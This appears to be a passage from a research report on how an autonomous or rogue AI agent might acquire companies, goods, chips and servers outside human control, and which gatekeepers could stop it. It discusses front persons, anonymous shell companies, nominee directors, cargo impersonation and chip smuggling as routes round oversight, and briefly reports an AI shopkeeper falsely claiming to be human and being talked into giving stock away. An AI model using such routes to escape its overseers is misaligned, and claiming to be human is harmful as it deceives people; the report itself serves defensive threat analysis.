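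Bayern and LoPucki disagree about whether removing the humans matters. Bayern argues that a program with one willing human collaborator can already do nearly everything that a memberless company would allow. LoPucki replies that the collaborator is a safeguard, because a human may refuse to do something cruel and the police can threaten a human with prison. Each additional collaborator must also be recruited and trusted, while an algorithm can be copied in moments.

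Both points seem right. If one collaborator is enough, a ban on memberless companies would not keep an agent out of the economy, but it would leave a person whom investigators could find and question.

LoPucki doubts that governments would act in time. States and small countries compete to sell company charters, and Delaware got 27% of its 2004 budget from company fees and taxes. A company threatened with regulation can also move its registration elsewhere without moving its operations.

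### Replies from company lawyers

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argued in 2017, and at greater length in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), that both New York law and the uniform LLC act allow companies without members only for brief periods. On this view, the 90-day rule is for cases such as when the last owner of a family company dies and the heirs need time to step in. Bayern (2019) responds to this kind of objection by asking how an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands who are powerless because they must act unanimously. This comparison makes the word "memberless" less important, but it does not settle how a court would read the statute.

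Recognition abroad is another weak point. Bayern expects that if one jurisdiction permits autonomous companies, they will be able to operate in others. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) questions this, because countries recognise each other's company forms on the assumption that they know what those forms are for. A German court used to American LLCs might not recognise one that nobody owns.

Many countries also require a human officer. A British company must have at least one human director, and the managing director of a German limited company must be human. LoPucki cites a German rule that makes shareholders liable for damage if they let an ineligible person run the company, knowingly or through gross negligence. These requirements are easy to satisfy on paper, since people sell their services as nominee directors and follow the real controller's instructions. LoPucki reports that the busiest nominees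 have each held more than 4,000 directorships.

Banks may be a bigger obstacle than company law. Bayern expected a memberless LLC to be able to open a bank account, but since 2018 a US Treasury rule has required banks to identify one individual with significant responsibility for managing a company customer, as well as anyone who owns 25% or more. A company run entirely by software has nobody to name, so it might be valid in Delaware and still be unable to pay a supplier in dollars unless a human agreed to pose as its manager.

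### What sellers of shell companies ask for

A shell company has no real business of its own and is often used to hold assets or hide an owner. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed firms that set up companies, to find out how easily a stranger could buy a shell company anonymously. *Global Shell Games* (2012) reports the results of more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

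International standards require these firms to identify their customers. The firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents.

The researchers randomly varied the emails to test whether signs of risk mattered. Some emails came from consultants in low-risk countries such as Norway. Others came from customers who worked in government procurement and were from a country known for corruption, or who worked for a Saudi charity and were from a country associated with terrorism. The corruption signals made little difference. The terrorism signals led to fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company, though some firms still made them. Reminding firms of the international rules did not improve compliance, and offering to pay extra for secrecy made it worse.

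An average compliance rate gives little protection against a customer who can keep asking. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of being an offer with no request for documents, ten replies would include at least one such offer about 92% of the time. An AI agent could write the emails at almost no cost.

The experiment is a limited guide to what an agent could do now. The emails are well over a decade old, and they recorded what firms asked for rather than whether they would have completed the sale. A company is also of limited use without a bank account. *Banking Bad?* reports a later experiment in which the same researchers wrote to banks, whose answers also varied only weakly with risk. But a bank has more chances to ask questions before it opens an account, so an encouraging email from a bank means less than one from a firm that sells companies.

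The difference between countries may be the most useful result for defenders. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Several havens had licensed and supervised these firms after years of foreign pressure, while most American states had not. This suggests that supervision works better than a rule alone.

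### Registers of real owners

Governments have tried to close this gap with registers of beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control a company. In January 2021 the US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, a version of a bill that LoPucki had thought in 2018 had little chance of passing. Companies began reporting in January 2024. In March 2025 an interim Treasury rule exempted all companies formed in the United States, so that only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. An agent's Delaware company would therefore not have had to report its owners.

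Britain has gone furthest in opening its register to the public. Anyone can look up the people who hold more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes, or otherwise control it. For years the registrar accepted whatever names companies supplied. On November 18, 2025, it began requiring new directors and controllers to verify their identities, and existing ones must do so over the following 12 months.

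EU countries also keep registers of companies' beneficial owners, which banks and authorities can consult. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down, on privacy grounds, a rule that had opened these registers to the general public. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and anti-corruption campaigners. Member states had until July 2026 to put that part into national law.

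All three systems were designed to find a hidden human, and none has an obvious way to record a company with no human owner. Under EU rules, such a company must list its senior managers instead, while a British company can state that it has no one to register. A bank or host could at least act on that statement, but a front person who verified their own identity and falsely claimed to own the company would leave no such signal. Investigators face much the same problem with sanctioned tankers owned by shell companies.

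### Which agent it is, and who answers for it

A company register shows who is responsible for a company, but not which AI agent acted. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an agent to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which tells agents apart so that the law can act against the one that caused the harm.

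Cryptography can show that a message came from whoever holds a particular key. If a supplier dealt with an agent using that key last month, it has some reason to think it is dealing with the same agent today. But two copies of an agent can share a key, an owner can replace the agent's model while keeping the key, and the supplier can't tell from the key whom to sue.

The largest public attempt to give agents an identity is ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026 for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Each registered agent gets a numbered token, which should point to a file describing its services and how to reach them. Customers can leave ratings in a separate registry. Registration does not require anyone to prove a legal name.

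In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one operator poses as many independent reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Had a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
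| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those reviewers were removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the roughly 173,000 registrations (7%) had a valid file that listed a service. Many of the others were placeholders. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but it cannot detect owners who do so from another wallet. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

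The token also doesn't reliably show whether an agent is the same one as before. Its owner can sell it like any other digital collectible, and the ratings go with it. A supplier could therefore trust a highly rated agent whose token was sold the day before.

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 26 networks by August 3, 2026. Their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May totals, so the two studies evidently counted differently and can't be compared to measure the registry's growth. Base had 10.5% of the identities but 79% of the ratings. Xiong and colleagues had flagged a larger share of reviewers on Base than on any other network they studied, so the number of ratings is not good evidence of real customers.

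Card networks rely on a bank having already identified the cardholder. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, registers agents and issues payment tokens that tie a cardholder's account to a particular agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from the same year, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop confirms the approval by checking the signature against a key that Visa recognises. The card links the purchase to a person who can be held responsible for it.

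These credentials would be useful against an agent that went rogue while shopping for its owner, because the bank or network could cancel them. They would work less well against an agent that had a front person's card from the start, because the front person could apply for the credential and the agent would then look more trustworthy to shops.

### Companies designed for AI

Arbel and colleagues propose providing both forms of identity through a new type of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. A public register would list each A-corp's owners, and the government would issue the company a digital key linking its agents to its assets. Registration would be compulsory in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

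The argument starts from agents' need for resources, especially computing, whatever their goals. If those resources belong to a registered company, a court can seize them. The agent that holds the company's key therefore has a reason to supervise any other agents it employs, since it could lose everything if one of them misbehaved. Companies whose agents worked against each other would run out of money, and the surviving companies would be those with stable, shared goals.

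However, stable goals are not necessarily lawful, and a company whose agents all cooperated in fraud could also survive until someone caught it. The threat of seizure applies only to assets inside the company, so a rogue agent could avoid it by keeping its money in a wallet and renting servers elsewhere. Like "Know Your Agent" checks, the scheme would miss an agent that posed as an ordinary human-run business.

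Other proposals would make the AI itself a legal person. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could do this and let an AI serve as a director or manager in its own right. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, adds that the company's owners should keep the power to remove the AI, a safeguard that a memberless company lacks.

Some US state legislatures have denied AI legal personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* criticises them for basing personhood on human genetics, a basis that cannot explain why corporations are legal persons. Such laws would probably not affect Bayern's argument, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only controls it.

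Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026, to create "automated companies" run by AI agents. Such a company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets would be available to compensate people its agents harmed. Arbel and colleagues object that the bill has no register of agents, no keys and no disclosure of owners, so a victim might never find out which company to sue.

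*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Argentina's bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). It was still a proposal in late September, when *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (iProfesional, 2026) reported experts' alarm about it. If the bill passed with these requirements, an agent would still have to find someone willing to accept unlimited personal liability for a company run by software.

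## Shipping and storing goods

An AI agent could order goods and arrange their delivery in the name of a company or a front person, but it would still depend on people who handle the goods and can inspect them. Suppose an agent sells desk lamps for $60 each. It buys a pallet of 200 from a factory in Vietnam, stores them in a warehouse in New Jersey and ships them one at a time to customers who order through an online marketplace. Other businesses sell each of these steps as a service, so the agent doesn't need to handle the lamps itself, but any of those businesses can refuse to serve it.

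### One pallet and one parcel

For goods shipped to the US by sea, the importer must send customs a security filing at least 24 hours before the container is loaded onto the ship. The filing names the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer and the address where the goods will end up, and gives the importer's registration number, usually a tax number. Most commercial imports worth more than $2,500 also need a customs bond, in which an insurer guarantees payment of the duties. Customs can tell the carrier not to load the container, and it can open the container on arrival or seize the contents.

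The marketplace has to find out who is selling the lamps. In the US, the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods, worth $5,000 or more in total, within a year. Marketplaces must collect and verify these sellers' bank account, tax number and contact details, and suspend those who refuse. The agent would cross both limits by selling its first pallet, for $12,000. A second pallet would take it past $20,000 a year, and it would then have to give buyers a name and address. The EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces to collect similar details, plus an identity document, before a trader's first sale.

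The carrier that delivers a lamp to a customer knows much less. It has the shipper's account and payment details, two addresses and the parcel's weight, and it rarely opens a box. Carriers check more when a shipment could endanger an aircraft. In the US, they may put freight on a passenger plane only if it comes from a shipper they have vetted. For a parcel that crosses a border, the carrier or postal service must also send customs the names, addresses and contents in advance.

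| Gatekeeper | What it sees | What it asks for | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Every listing, sale and complaint | Bank account, tax number, contact details | Remove listings, hold the seller's money |
| Carrier | Addresses, weight and the outside of the box | An account, payment, declared contents | Refuse to collect or deliver |
| Customs | The declaration, and the goods if officers open the box | Importer's number, bond, advance data | Block loading, refuse entry, seize |
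| Warehouse | The goods themselves, for as long as they stay | A contract, company details, payment | Refuse goods, or hold them against unpaid bills |
| Receiver | The goods and the sender's label | Usually nothing | Send them back, complain, dispute the payment |

These gatekeepers want a company that can pay duties and answer complaints, and they look for goods that are illegal, dangerous or undervalued. None of them tests whether a human runs the business, so a front company selling ordinary lamps would pass. But it would leave matching names and addresses in several sets of records, which would help an investigator who already suspected it.

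The number of parcels limits what customs can do with its data. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 1.36 billion parcels, or 3.7 million a day, entered the US under an exemption for goods worth up to $800. The government suspended the exemption in August 2025, so senders have to declare more, but officers can still open only a small fraction of the parcels.

### Why storage is easier to control than transport

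Goods are easier to stop in storage than in transit. A parcel spends only hours in any one place, among thousands of others, and an officer has to find it before it moves on. A pallet of lamps in a warehouse can stay at one address for weeks. Somebody has signed a lease or service contract for the space, and the warehouse operator has the keys and a stock list. The contract normally lets the operator inspect the goods. Police can get a warrant for a fixed address, and a court can order officers to seize what they find there.

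The agent would also find it hard to escape the warehouse operator's control. A program can copy itself to another host in minutes, but 200 lamps can't leave a warehouse unless the staff load them onto a truck. If the agent had paid $30 for each lamp, an operator that refused to release them would be holding $6,000 of its stock.

Warehouses are much less useful for finding an agent nobody suspects. There are thousands of them, as well as self-storage units that rent by the month. Their operators have little reason to ask who is behind a tenant that pays on time. A seller can also avoid holding stock by having the factory ship each order directly to the customer, which is common, although deliveries are slower.

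### Reshipping through private homes

The best measurements of people hiding where parcels go come from research on stolen credit cards. Many American shops stopped sending goods to countries with a lot of card fraud, such as Russia. Criminals responded by having the shops deliver to people in the US who had answered work-from-home advertisements. These recruits, known as mules, repack the goods and send them abroad. In *Drops for Stuff*, Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015) worked with the FBI and postal inspectors to analyse data from seven websites that organised this trade between 2010 and 2015.

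The busiest site forwarded 5,996 packages in nine months, more than 20 a day, and its records listed 881 mules. More than half of the goods were Apple products. The researchers estimated that each site handled goods worth $1.8 million to $7.3 million a year. Some operators charged thieves a flat $50 to $70 a package, and others took up to half the item's value.

Hao and colleagues also estimated the size of the whole trade, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Over seven months, two of the sites had used the cards of 761 and 3,569 people, and three people were on both lists. If both sites drew their victims at random from the same population, its size would be

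761 × 3,569 / 3 ≈ 905,000 people in seven months,

or about 1.55 million a year. Multiplying by an average loss of $1,157 gives $1.8 billion a year. The weak point is that the estimate depends on just three people. With an overlap that small, chance alone would allow anything from about $600 million to almost $9 billion, so the figures for individual sites are much more reliable.

Each mule worked for about 30 days. Operators promised a monthly salary, $2,500 in one case, and cut off contact when the first payment was due, so the short stint does not mean that mules were caught quickly. The sites lasted much longer. One was active for at least 12 months, and several were still running when the researchers submitted the paper.

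Carriers disrupted the trade for a while. Thieves had been paying for postage with stolen cards, and when carriers began checking those cards thoroughly, they stopped shipments and discovered mules. Operators responded by banning stolen cards for postage, with fines of up to $1,000, and buying labels through intermediaries that got volume discounts. A label for a five-pound package to Russia then cost them about $52 instead of the normal $73.

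The destinations were harder to change. On the three sites with usable labels, between 86% and 91% of packages went to the Moscow area. Hao and colleagues suggested that inspectors focus on such destinations, and that carriers watch for accounts that buy labels for many unconnected senders. They did not test either idea. Focusing on destinations is promising because a thief has to collect the goods somewhere, and each new address takes effort to arrange.

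An agent that paid for its goods honestly would attract less attention than these thieves, because no cardholder would dispute the charge. It could use a legal forwarding service or a private mailbox instead of a deceived mule, but US postal rules require mailbox renters to show two forms of identification.

### Trucks under false names

Freight also has the opposite weakness, in that the shipper may not know who the carrier is. A company with a full truckload often gives the job to a broker, who offers it to trucking firms online and checks the chosen firm's registration number and insurance papers. Thieves use a real firm's public details to pose as that firm and collect the load. The warehouse worker releases it because the truck arrives with the right reference number. The owner may not notice the theft until the delivery is late.

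CargoNet, a company that records cargo crime in the US and Canada, counted about 3,600 incidents in each of 2024 and 2025. Estimated losses rose from about $455 million to about $725 million, so thieves were choosing more valuable loads. These totals also include burglaries and stolen trailers, so they are an upper limit on losses from impersonation. In 2025, the US trucking regulator began verifying the identity of new applicants, which makes it harder to register an invented firm but does little to stop someone from impersonating a real one.

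An AI agent would probably be good at the emails, forms and phone calls this fraud involves. It would still need a truck, a driver and somewhere to unload, and each of those involves a person who could later describe what happened. An agent with its own stock could also be the victim, since it could not check the driver's licence in person at the loading dock.

### Smuggled AI chips

An agent might try to buy its own processors to avoid relying on cloud hosts. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities paid $1.7 million for 56 restricted Nvidia chips, or about $30,000 each. Eight chips at that price would cost $243,000, as much as renting eight H100s for 15 months.

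A front company in the United States can buy such a server legally. The closest thing to a test of whether governments could prevent such purchases is the American effort, since October 2022, to keep advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI computing power in China and about 3% of the world's.

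Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the export-side estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists reported as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated reports and for undetected smuggling, which raised the total to about 530,000. For the China-side estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

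The most doubtful input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured this share for chips. The agreement between the two approaches is only slightly reassuring, because both rely partly on the same journalism. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 for that year.

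According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures seldom match exactly, but one would expect a gap like this $3.2 billion if exporters were hiding the servers' destination.

Prosecutors have brought several large chip-smuggling cases since November 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven people charged in four American cases covering about $974 million of goods. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine more people in August 2026 (*Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, China Economic Review, 2026). Many of the allegations have not gone to trial.

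| Case | What prosecutors describe |
|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | A firm with an estate agent's name exported 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand; agents stopped 50 H200s |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of H100s and H200s, shipped or nearly shipped under labels such as "adapter modules" |
| Super Micro staff | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian firm, at least $510 million of which went on to China |
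| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers sent through Kuala Lumpur |
| Nvidia manager and others, Taiwan | 130 servers with B300 chips |

These cases involve the same gatekeepers as the lamps, and smugglers got past each of them. They placed orders through shell companies and put false labels on the boxes. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the Super Micro group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. In the Taiwanese case, the alleged central figure worked for the chipmaker. The prosecutions also came late. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US government's hold on shipments to Super Micro's customer and the indictment.

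Large orders may attract a check. Epoch AI cites a broker whose $120 million order was so big that Nvidia had to send staff to see the equipment installed. A single server would not trigger such a check. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-processor server. Epoch AI also lists a smaller case, involving a college student with six A100s.

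An agent needs one server, and the smugglers moved tens of thousands, so export controls of this kind would be very unlikely to stop it from getting one. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers can advertise openly once the goods arrive, and their customers can install them without hiding. But a rogue agent that governments were hunting might have no country where its server was safe.

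The rules are also still changing. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the US has allowed case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of the H200 since January 2026, which could allow up to a million exports. That should reduce demand for smuggled H200s. But Washington is also tightening controls on intermediary countries. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that advanced chips going to five countries will need licences, with an exception for US-headquartered businesses.

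### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are after they are sold. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods: inspecting the building, having the company attest to the location, and having the chip answer a signal.

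The third method can rest on simple physics. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers after t milliseconds can be at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres away.

If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. As long as the key stays secret, a distant chip cannot appear close. However, a slow reply proves little, because network delays can also slow a nearby chip's reply.

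The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. The bill is one of three that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on December 3, 2026. Congress has not yet passed the package.

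Location checks show which country a chip is in. A rogue agent's server in Ohio would pass, because chips are allowed there. To catch it, somebody would have to link each chip to its owner, as in the chip registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed, and then notice that the owner was a front. The checks would be more useful once investigators knew which company had bought the server, because they could then ask for the chip's last reported location instead of searching for it. Lawmakers would also have to specify what happens when a chip stops responding.

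### What a server needs after delivery

Nvidia's own eight-processor H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. An ordinary American wall circuit can supply about 1.4 kilowatts continuously, so the server needs an electrician before it needs anything else. At full load for a month it would use

10.2 × 730 ≈ 7,450 kilowatt-hours,

roughly what eight American homes use. At an illustrative 15 cents per kilowatt-hour that is about $1,100. Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat, and removing it takes about as much air conditioning as a family house.

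The machine will also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 59% of them caused by faults in the graphics processors. Across 2,048 servers, that averages one such fault per server every 15 months. Some faults only need a restart, but others need a replacement part and a person to fit it. The manufacturer will ask for a serial number and a customer's name before it honours a warranty.

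An agent could rent space for its server in a data centre, where staff would provide power, cooling and repairs. Its contract would be with a company that keeps a list of authorised visitors and can unplug the machine. If it rented a small commercial unit instead, it would deal with a landlord and an electricity company. The electricity company could cut off this one tenant without affecting anyone else, which it can't do to a single customer in a large data centre. But it would need a reason, and a steady load of ten kilowatts wouldn't stand out because it is normal for a small business.

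Buying hardware therefore replaces one gatekeeper with several weaker ones. The agent would no longer face a host that can suspend it with a few clicks, and its new suppliers would know less about what it was doing. But it would have $243,000 of equipment at a fixed address. Losing a rented H100 server six days early costs about $3,200. If police seized a server the agent owned, the loss could be nearly 80 times as much, and the agent would have to buy a replacement, have it delivered and get it installed.

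### Shops run by AI

Companies have already put AI agents in charge of businesses that sell physical goods, with the developers' consent and human help. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Anthropic chose a straightforward business so that it could learn something about the model if the shop failed. Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

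By August 2025 there were seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Andon Labs restocked the machines, sometimes helped with orders, and charged the agents a fee. The fee makes the trial more realistic than one with free labour, because an agent in business for itself would have to pay for the same work. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later manipulated the agent running another of these machines into giving away all its stock.

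The next step was a full-sized shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. It was run by an agent called Luna, which had $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. People did the rest. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found attendants greeting customers and filling shelves.

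KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports early mistakes with staff schedules and large orders of goods the shop did not need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that a reporter from SFGate found no customers five months after the opening and that the shop was losing money fast. In August, Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the lateness rule it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

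Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an AI agent called Mona control of it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes strong trade in the first two weeks, but customers' curiosity alone could explain that, and two weeks is too short to show a profit. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that these businesses have no human "decision-makers", although they still employ people for the physical work.

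The losses are limited evidence of poor management, because many shops run by people lose money in their first six months and nobody ran a comparable shop under a human manager. The agents also had help that a rogue agent would lack, most importantly a real company to sign the lease and answer to the landlord, the staff and the tax office. If Andon Labs gave up the lease, Luna would lose the shop even if it was managing the stock well.

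Agents have not yet done better when they choose the business themselves. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models come up with businesses and compete to make the most real-world profit. In early December 2026 it listed fifteen businesses, including one that printed funeral programmes the same day. Ten had sold nothing, the other five had made twelve sales between them, and all fifteen were losing money. Their combined loss was $2,742, an average of $183 each, whereas Luna's shop began with $100,000 and a three-year lease. An agent with little money could afford many losses this small, but probably not the failure of a shop like Luna's.

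## What sanctioned tanker fleets show about control at sea

An oil tanker can't go unnoticed the way one of thousands of businesses selling desk lamps can, because it may be 250 metres long and analysts can follow it by radio signal and satellite from the loading terminal to the buyer. Since 2022, Western governments have tried to control the tankers that carry Russian oil. Most of that oil now travels in a shadow fleet, made up of tankers that carry sanctioned oil under opaque ownership and without mainstream Western insurance. Governments have identified and publicly listed these ships, but they are still sailing.

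### Who can stop a tanker

A tanker's owner has to register it in a country, and the tanker then flies that country's flag. On the high seas, a foreign warship generally needs the flag country's consent to board. A registry can remove a ship, which leaves the ship stateless until another country registers it.

The owner also needs insurance against oil spills and collisions, because many ports turn away ships without it. Most owners buy it from mutual associations called P&I (protection and indemnity) clubs. The twelve clubs of the International Group, most of them run from Europe, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

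The registered owner is often a shell company with a single ship, while a separate management firm hires the crew and arranges repairs. Banks lend money for the ship and handle payment for the cargo. The destination port has to let the ship in, and a terminal has to unload it. Even if the management firm, banks, port and terminal are all willing to serve the ship, a government can still send a navy or coastguard to board it.

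Governments can put a tanker itself on a sanctions list, an advantage they lack against web hosts such as Aeza, which responded to sanctions by moving its internet addresses to a new company. A tanker's owner can change its name, flag and paperwork almost as easily, but the ship keeps the same identification number from construction to scrapping, so governments can still identify it.

### How the price cap was meant to work

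The G7 countries and their allies wanted Russia to earn less from its oil without taking the oil off the market, which would have raised prices. They stopped buying most of it themselves but let their companies ship, insure and finance it for other customers who paid no more than a set price. The cap took effect in December 2022 at $60 a barrel for crude, according to American Action Forum's *Oil in the Shadows*. Russia could use Western-controlled tankers and insurance only if it sold at the lower price, as *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (2022) explains, so the cap gave the West leverage only while Russia needed those services.

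This gave Russia a strong reason to acquire its own tankers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the world price is $80 a barrel, a buyer wants $10 off for a cargo outside the cap, and the extra shipping costs $3. The exporter receives $67 a barrel instead of $60 under the cap. A tanker that carries 700,000 barrels nine times a year would bring in an extra $44 million.

Russia spent a reported $14 billion building the fleet, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, and The Cipher Brief's *Maritime Sanctions Taskforce Conference Report* puts its size at about 1,000 vessels. That averages $14 million per vessel, so a ship in this example would pay for itself in about four months.

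The advantage disappears when Russian oil sells for less than the cap, because Western tankers can then carry it legally. European governments have responded to lower prices by lowering the cap. It fell to $47.60 in September 2025, according to S&P Global. Brooks and Harris (2026) report in *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions* that the EU has now frozen it at $44 until July 2027.

### How Russia replaced Western services

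Russia needed ships before anything else. Brooks and Harris (2025), in *Where did Russia’s shadow fleet come from?*, traced the tankers' ownership and found that Western companies had sold most of them, with Greek operators by far the biggest sellers.

The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, has tracked the fleet's growth. It counts a tanker as part of the shadow fleet if its owner, manager, flag and insurer all have no known links to the countries enforcing the cap. The figures below come from *The Role of the Russian Flag in Shadow Fleet Operations* (Petrenko, Kravtsev and colleagues, 2026).

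| Quarter | Shadow tankers carrying Russian oil | Russia's seaborne oil exports, million barrels | Share on shadow tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 148 | 552 | 16% |
| April–June 2023 | 288 | 582 | 37% |
| October–December 2024 | 369 | 514 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | 326 | 520 | 53% |
| January–March 2026 | 342 | 503 | 58% |

The drop in oil carried by the shadow fleet in early 2025 followed a large American sanctions listing in January. Total exports hardly changed, so the oil that left the shadow fleet went back to tankers with Western links, as the cap's designers wanted. Falling oil prices also helped, because more cargoes could be sold under the cap.

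Russian companies took over the insurance. Petrenko and colleagues could identify an insurer for only 30 of the 81 Russian-flagged shadow tankers, and Sogaz and AlfaStrakhovanie cover most of those 30. If an uninsured tanker spilled its cargo, a coastal country might have nobody to pay for the clean-up.

New firms also took over management, often of the same ships. The United States sanctioned Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, in February 2024. Six companies that run its former tankers carried 61% of the oil shipped under the Russian flag in early 2026. These successors resemble the shell companies that researchers found easy to buy by email.

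Russia replaced Western services less completely for refined products than for crude. In November 2025, tankers insured by the International Group still carried 66% of Russia's product exports but only 21% of its crude (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2025, *Russian Oil Tracker*).

KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, the latest month with data, Russia exported 5.4 million barrels of oil a day by sea, and shadow tankers carried 3.6 million of them, or two-thirds. Total exports were 6.2% lower than a year earlier, but the shadow fleet's were 8.1% higher. The fleet had 184 tankers at work that month, 93% of them more than 15 years old. Ships managed by Chinese and Russian firms carried 65% of the fleet's oil. China received 30% of the fleet's oil and India 15%, while the destination of 47% was unknown.

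### Why a listed ship can keep sailing

When the EU sanctions a tanker, it closes EU ports to the ship and bars EU companies from serving it. A tanker that loads in Russia, has Russian insurance and a manager in Dubai, and unloads in India needs neither EU ports nor EU services. Its route may take it through the Danish straits and the English Channel, but foreign ships have a right of passage there.

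Tankers under EU sanctions still carry much of Russia's oil. In June 2026, tankers that the EU had already listed carried 48% of Russia's seaborne oil exports, equal to 89% of the shadow fleet's volume, according to the July edition of the tracker (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker*). Of the 596 oil tankers that the EU had listed since August 2024, 431 (72%) later loaded at a Russian port at least once. Together they moved 1.03 billion barrels after their listings, or 26% of Russia's seaborne oil exports in that period. The other 165 did not return for Russian oil, but some of them would have been scrapped or moved to other trades even without being listed.

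When the United States lists a ship, it also threatens secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreigners who deal with that ship. An Indian port operator can ignore the European list, but it may need American banks. Brooks argues in *Shadow Fleet Impunity in the Baltic* that this is why foreign ports turn away ships on the American list.

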